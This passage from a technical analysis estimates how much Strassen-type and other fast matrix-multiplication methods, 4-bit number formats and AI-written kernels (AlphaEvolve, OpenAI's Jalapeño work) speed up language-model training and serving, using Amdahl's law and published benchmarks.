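| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 3,072 | 242 | 353 |
| NVIDIA's internal 2-trillion model | 3,072 | 10,240 | 421 | 252 |
| Llama 3 405B (dense) | 16,384 | 53,248 | 2,218 | 1,340 |

None of the expert layers reaches the threshold of 500, which assumes that classical products run at peak speed. At a more realistic 70% of peak, the threshold falls to 350, and two of the eight expert products meet it, one of them barely. For Llama 3 405B, one round would make the wider product about 11% faster on a B200, close to the limit of 14%.

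A kernel that forms the sums on the chip would avoid some of the memory traffic included in this condition, but multiplying smaller blocks is also slower per operation. On an H100, Xie and colleagues found that eight half-size products in 8-bit whole numbers took 1.10 to 1.13 times as long as one full-size product. Seven would take 0.96 to 0.99 times as long. That leaves 1% to 4% of the full-size product's time for all the additions, and the classical method was faster on that chip.

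So the best candidates are dense models with very wide layers, either in training with large batches or in prefill with prompts short enough that attention doesn't dominate the computation. Image and video generators are also promising, because many of them process the whole picture or clip at every step and have no decode stage. Consistent with this, FalconGEMM used Strassen-type algorithms on the H20 for far more of the layers in HunyuanVideo than in DeepSeek-R1.

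### The gain for a whole workload

For training, we can use the measured speedups directly in Amdahl's law. The next table assumes that every matrix product outside attention speeds up by either 11%, FalconGEMM's average for Strassen-type algorithms in 16-bit on the H20, or 22%, Jangda's best result.

| Share of time in matrix products | Products 11% faster | Products 22% faster | Products take no time |
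|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (Llama 3 405B) | 7% faster | 14% faster | 3.3 times as fast |
| 60% (Llama 3 8B) | 6% faster | 12% faster | 2.5 times as fast |
| 50% (upper limit for DeepSeek-V3) | 5% faster | 10% faster | 2 times as fast |
| 25% (upper limit for DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend, without communication) | 3% faster | 5% faster | 1.3 times as fast |

The first column of gains is optimistic for most training runs, because it applies a result from the H20 to chips with much faster arithmetic. The second is more optimistic still, because it assumes that every product does as well as the best case in Jangda's tests. For DeepSeek-V3 on a B200, the real gain is probably close to zero. Its experts hold about 23 billion of the 37 billion weights each token uses, and their layers are too narrow to benefit. If the remaining products took a quarter of the training step and became 4% faster, the step would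 be 1% faster. A dense model as wide as Llama 3 405B might gain around 5%, less any waiting that the slower products had hidden.

When a model answers a request, the gain depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The following estimate is for a dense model with 32 billion 16-bit weights on one B200, and leaves out attention and the caches. Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens (prefill) takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 operations, or about 0.37 seconds at 70% of peak speed. Generating the answer (decode) requires reading all the weights for each token, which takes 8 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 seconds. If the GPU decodes 32 requests together, each accounts for 0.25 seconds of that time, and prefill makes up 59% of the total GPU time. OpenAI used prompts and answers of about these lengths in its tests of Jalapeño.

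In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the H20, prefill became 12.2% faster in 16-bit, the best result so far for a whole stage of a language model in that format. If a B200 could match that speedup, the server in this example could handle about 7% more requests. If the lengths are reversed, as when a model generates long reasoning for a short question, a 1,000-token prompt takes 0.05 seconds and an 8,000-token answer takes 2 seconds of shared time. Prefill is then 2% of the work, so making it 12.2% faster gains about 0.2%.

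## Where measured speed gains have come from

Google reported in May 2025 that it had cut the training time of its Gemini language models by 1% while still multiplying matrices by the classical method. The gain came from a better rule for choosing tile sizes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system of the same name found both this rule and the 48-product identity for 4-by-4 matrices.

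AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs. Language models propose changes to them, an automated test runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Here the program was the rule that picks tile sizes from the dimensions of a product, and the score was the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The best tile size depends on the chip's fast memory and on the other operations merged into the same kernel, so a single rule that suits every shape is hard to write by hand. The kernel ran 23% faster with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the experts' rule.

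By Amdahl's law, a kernel that saves 1% of total training time by running 23% faster must have taken up about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also made a widely used attention kernel, FlashAttention, up to 32.5% faster by editing the low-level instructions a compiler had produced. Google DeepMind does not report how much this change sped up a whole model.

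Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the tool's first year, includes a much larger gain. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks, and the model's quality also improved. The report doesn't describe the chips, the changes or how well Klarna had tuned the original program. The better quality suggests that AlphaEvolve changed more than kernels, and Klarna's program probably had more room for improvement than Google's.

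### AI-written kernels on Jalapeño

In August 2026, OpenAI compared AI-written and expert-written programs for selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of its open-weight model GPT-OSS. The AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the expert-written ones. Both ran on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, so the whole difference came from software.

OpenAI notes that these figures apply to the blocks, not the full model, and it doesn't give the blocks' share of the running time. The model would run about 20% to 30% faster if the blocks took half of that time, and 7% to 10% faster if they took a fifth.

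The size of a speedup also depends on the baseline. Jalapeño was a new chip, so its engineers had not had much time to improve their kernels. On a B200, the best kernels for large matrix products already reach 60% to 90% of the chip's peak speed, so no kernel using the classical method could be 1.8 times as fast.

### Serving many requests

The software that serves a model includes kernels, as well as code that decides how many requests to process together and where to keep their caches. OpenAI also tested Jalapeño as a complete system on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the NVIDIA systems in the comparison.

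That gain combines a new chip with new software, and OpenAI doesn't separate their effects. It also depends on measuring speed per watt. On DeepSeek-R1, Jalapeño processed 19,641 tokens per second for each kilowatt of rated chip power, compared with 11,781 for NVIDIA's GB300. But the GB300 has twice the power rating, so it processed more per chip, at about 16,500 tokens per second compared with about 13,700 for Jalapeño.

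The same test shows how much efficiency depends on how a system serves requests, even on the same hardware. When the GB300 system answered each user as fast as it could, at 169 tokens per second, it processed only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, a hundredth of its peak. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of requests it handled together, since reading the weights takes as long for one request as for a hundred. Handling more requests together makes each user wait longer for each token, so a company can't always use the most efficient setting. Still, the choice of setting affects the cost of an answer far more than any known matrix algorithm does.

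### Smaller numbers

Whole-model speed measurements are easier to find for number formats. *Quartet II* (2026) describes a method for training language models that computes many of their matrix products in the 4-bit format NVFP4. On a B200 GPU, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained 1.48 times as fast as in BF16. The speedup grew with model size, reaching 1.68 times at 11 billion parameters.

On an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, switching a model with 1.1 billion parameters from BF16 to a 4-bit method raised its speed by 86%, from 28,000 to 52,000 tokens per second. Better tuning in BF16 could have gained at most 9%, because that version already ran at 92% of the chip's peak. About 60% of the time in the 4-bit run went to operations that the method doesn't change, so the other operations must have become about three times as fast.

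Training with 4 bits has also been faster than training with 8 bits in tests. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) reports that the full version of its method ran 1.39 to 1.53 times as fast as FP8 in the forward pass and about 1.6 times as fast in the backward pass. These timings are for models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and exclude communication, data loading and the weight update.

The precautions that keep 4-bit training accurate, such as leaving some layers in BF16, reduce the speed gain. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured this effect on one GB200 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The standard recipe ran 96 of 112 layers in 4 bits and applied a transform that spreads out unusually large numbers. Moving the other 16 layers to 4 bits and dropping the transform raised the speed by 21.2%, in a measurement that again excluded communication and weight updates.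 The test doesn't show how much each of the two changes contributed.

Faster training steps also don't save time if the model needs many more of them. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares NVFP4 with MXFP4, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens in each format. The MXFP4 version ended with a worse loss and needed considerably more training to match the NVFP4 version.

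The next table puts these gains beside the best whole-stage result for Strassen-type algorithms in 16-bit.

| Change | Compared with | Gain on one operation or block | Gain on a whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's tile sizes, Gemini | experts' rule | 23% faster | training time 1% shorter |
| AI-written kernels, Jalapeño | experts' kernels | 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast | not reported |
| NVFP4 training, B200 (*Quartet II*) | BF16 | varies by layer | 1.48 to 1.68 times as fast |
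| Strassen-type algorithms, H20 (Zhu and colleagues) | classical kernels | 7.5% faster on average | prefill 12.2% faster |
| Any algorithm with an exponent near 9/4 | classical kernels | none measured | none measured |

The first three rows all use the classical method. The speedups aren't directly comparable because the chips and baselines differ, but 4-bit training gains several times as much as the Strassen-type algorithms. It also leaves those algorithms almost no room for rounding error.

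### Small identities from polynomial packings

The 9/4 work could still have a practical effect if someone extracted a small, exact block identity from it. Pass's construction starts from polynomial packings. The full algorithm needs astronomically large blocks, but a single packing can be tiny. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* gives the conditions on a packing's size, and the smallest case that saves anything has three source products.

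Let A have the coefficients a₀ and a₁. Multiplying A by each of four numbers takes eight multiplications, and computing the sum a₀q₁ + a₁q₀ takes two more. The packing does all of this with three polynomial products of three multiplications each, so it uses nine multiplications instead of ten. But four of the results contain an error proportional to the parameter ε. Running the packing twice, with ε and −ε, and averaging the results removes the error exactly, but this takes 18 multiplications, which is more than the ten needed without the packing.

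This packing isn't yet a matrix product either, and no one appears to have published a small identity derived from Pass's algorithm or Shpilka's. Deriving one still requires a way to remove or avoid ε without losing the saving at small sizes. The identity would also need few enough additions to be worth running on a GPU.

Other researchers are improving small identities by different means. For 3-by-3 matrices, the best known methods use 23 products, compared with 27 for the classical method. The papers cited in *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) show the number of additions falling from 60 in August 2025 to 58, 56, 55, 52 and finally 51 in September 2026. All of these papers appeared before OpenAI's proof of 2 October.

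Even 51 additions are too many for a GPU that does them separately. At MLC's B200 timings for 4,096-row blocks, skipping four products saves 348 microseconds, but 51 additions take 918. The recipe would break even at 19 additions. One of the 51-addition recipes also uses an alternative basis, so converting the matrices would add to the time.

The number of products may not fall any further. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 23 is the minimum in arithmetic modulo 2. Any recipe with whole-number coefficients also works modulo 2, so it needs at least 23 products too. Recipes with fractions such as 1/2 might still do better. The 9/4 theorem is not very informative about the small grids that engineers can use. For 3x3 grids, it gives a minimum of only 12.

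### Starting points for computer search

A computer search might find a recipe that nobody has derived by hand. One common method, the flip graph, starts from a complete recipe and changes it step by step. Suppose two products, u·v and u·w, share their first factor u and go into the outputs with coefficients c and d. The program can replace them with u·(v + w) and u·w, with coefficients c and d − c, without changing the answer. After many of these replacements, called flips, two products sometimes match closely enough to merge, and the recipe then needs one fewer product. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026), which presents a large dataset of 23-product recipes, cites several flip-graph searches.

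In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote an optimisation program, and each version ran for about five hours on one GPU. The results improved when each new version started from the best solution the previous version had found.

Such a search needs a recipe small enough to store, and Pass's block identity is far too large for any computer to write down. The finite form of Li's lemma could be stored, but it relies on very high powers of ε and is far larger than the recipes in the 3-by-3 searches. A program could instead search among small packings and include the work of removing ε in each packing's score. This seems the most promising version of the idea, but there is no published attempt at it.

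Xie has proposed something related for mathematics. The survey *What the Machine Invented* collects reusable ideas from OpenAI's proofs, including an entropy inequality from the 9/4 proof. It also describes a follow-up that used a lemma from another OpenAI paper, on circuits of depth three, to prove a lower bound for every fixed depth. People have begun to reuse parts of these proofs, but that follow-up produced another theorem, not a faster program.

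### No near-n² method for exact products

The lower bound could also redirect research. It disproves what Maier calls a long-standing conjecture, that a general exact method could come close to n² operations, so theorists can now work on other problems. They might turn to approximate products or to matrices with special structure, where the theorem does not rule out faster methods and AI developers have more to gain.

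There is no evidence of such a shift yet, and it would be surprising to find any less than two weeks after publication. The effect on engineering is probably small in any case. At n = 8,192, an algorithm with exponent 2 and a constant of 1 would have cut the operation count by a factor of 8,192, while the theorem limits bilinear algorithms to a factor of 861. The best Strassen-type kernels in the GPU tests on current AI chips gain about 22%. That is so far below either limit that the lower one gives engineers no reason to change what they work on next.

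### The theorem and the model that proved it

The model behind the proof may matter more for AI speed than the proof itself. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts came mainly from an unreleased internal model, which received about 4,000 research problems. The selected results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute each. A system that can solve hard problems with that amount of compute might also find better kernels, especially since a computer can automatically check a kernel's output and measure its speed.

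The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex with GPT-Astra in its work on Jalapeño, and published the results more than five weeks before the proof of the upper bound. The results show that AI can write fast kernels, but they don't measure how well the model that proved the theorem can write them. Skill at long proofs may not carry over fully to writing kernels, because a good kernel depends on details of the chip such as memory layout and power limits.

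AlphaEvolve has been used to optimize both the bound on ω and running time. It helped lower the record bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. At n = 8,192, that would save about 0.15% of the operations if both algorithms had the same constant, but no one runs either of them. When optimizing for running time, AlphaEvolve made a kernel in daily use 23% faster. That kernel still multiplies matrices classically, so its speed doesn't depend on ω.
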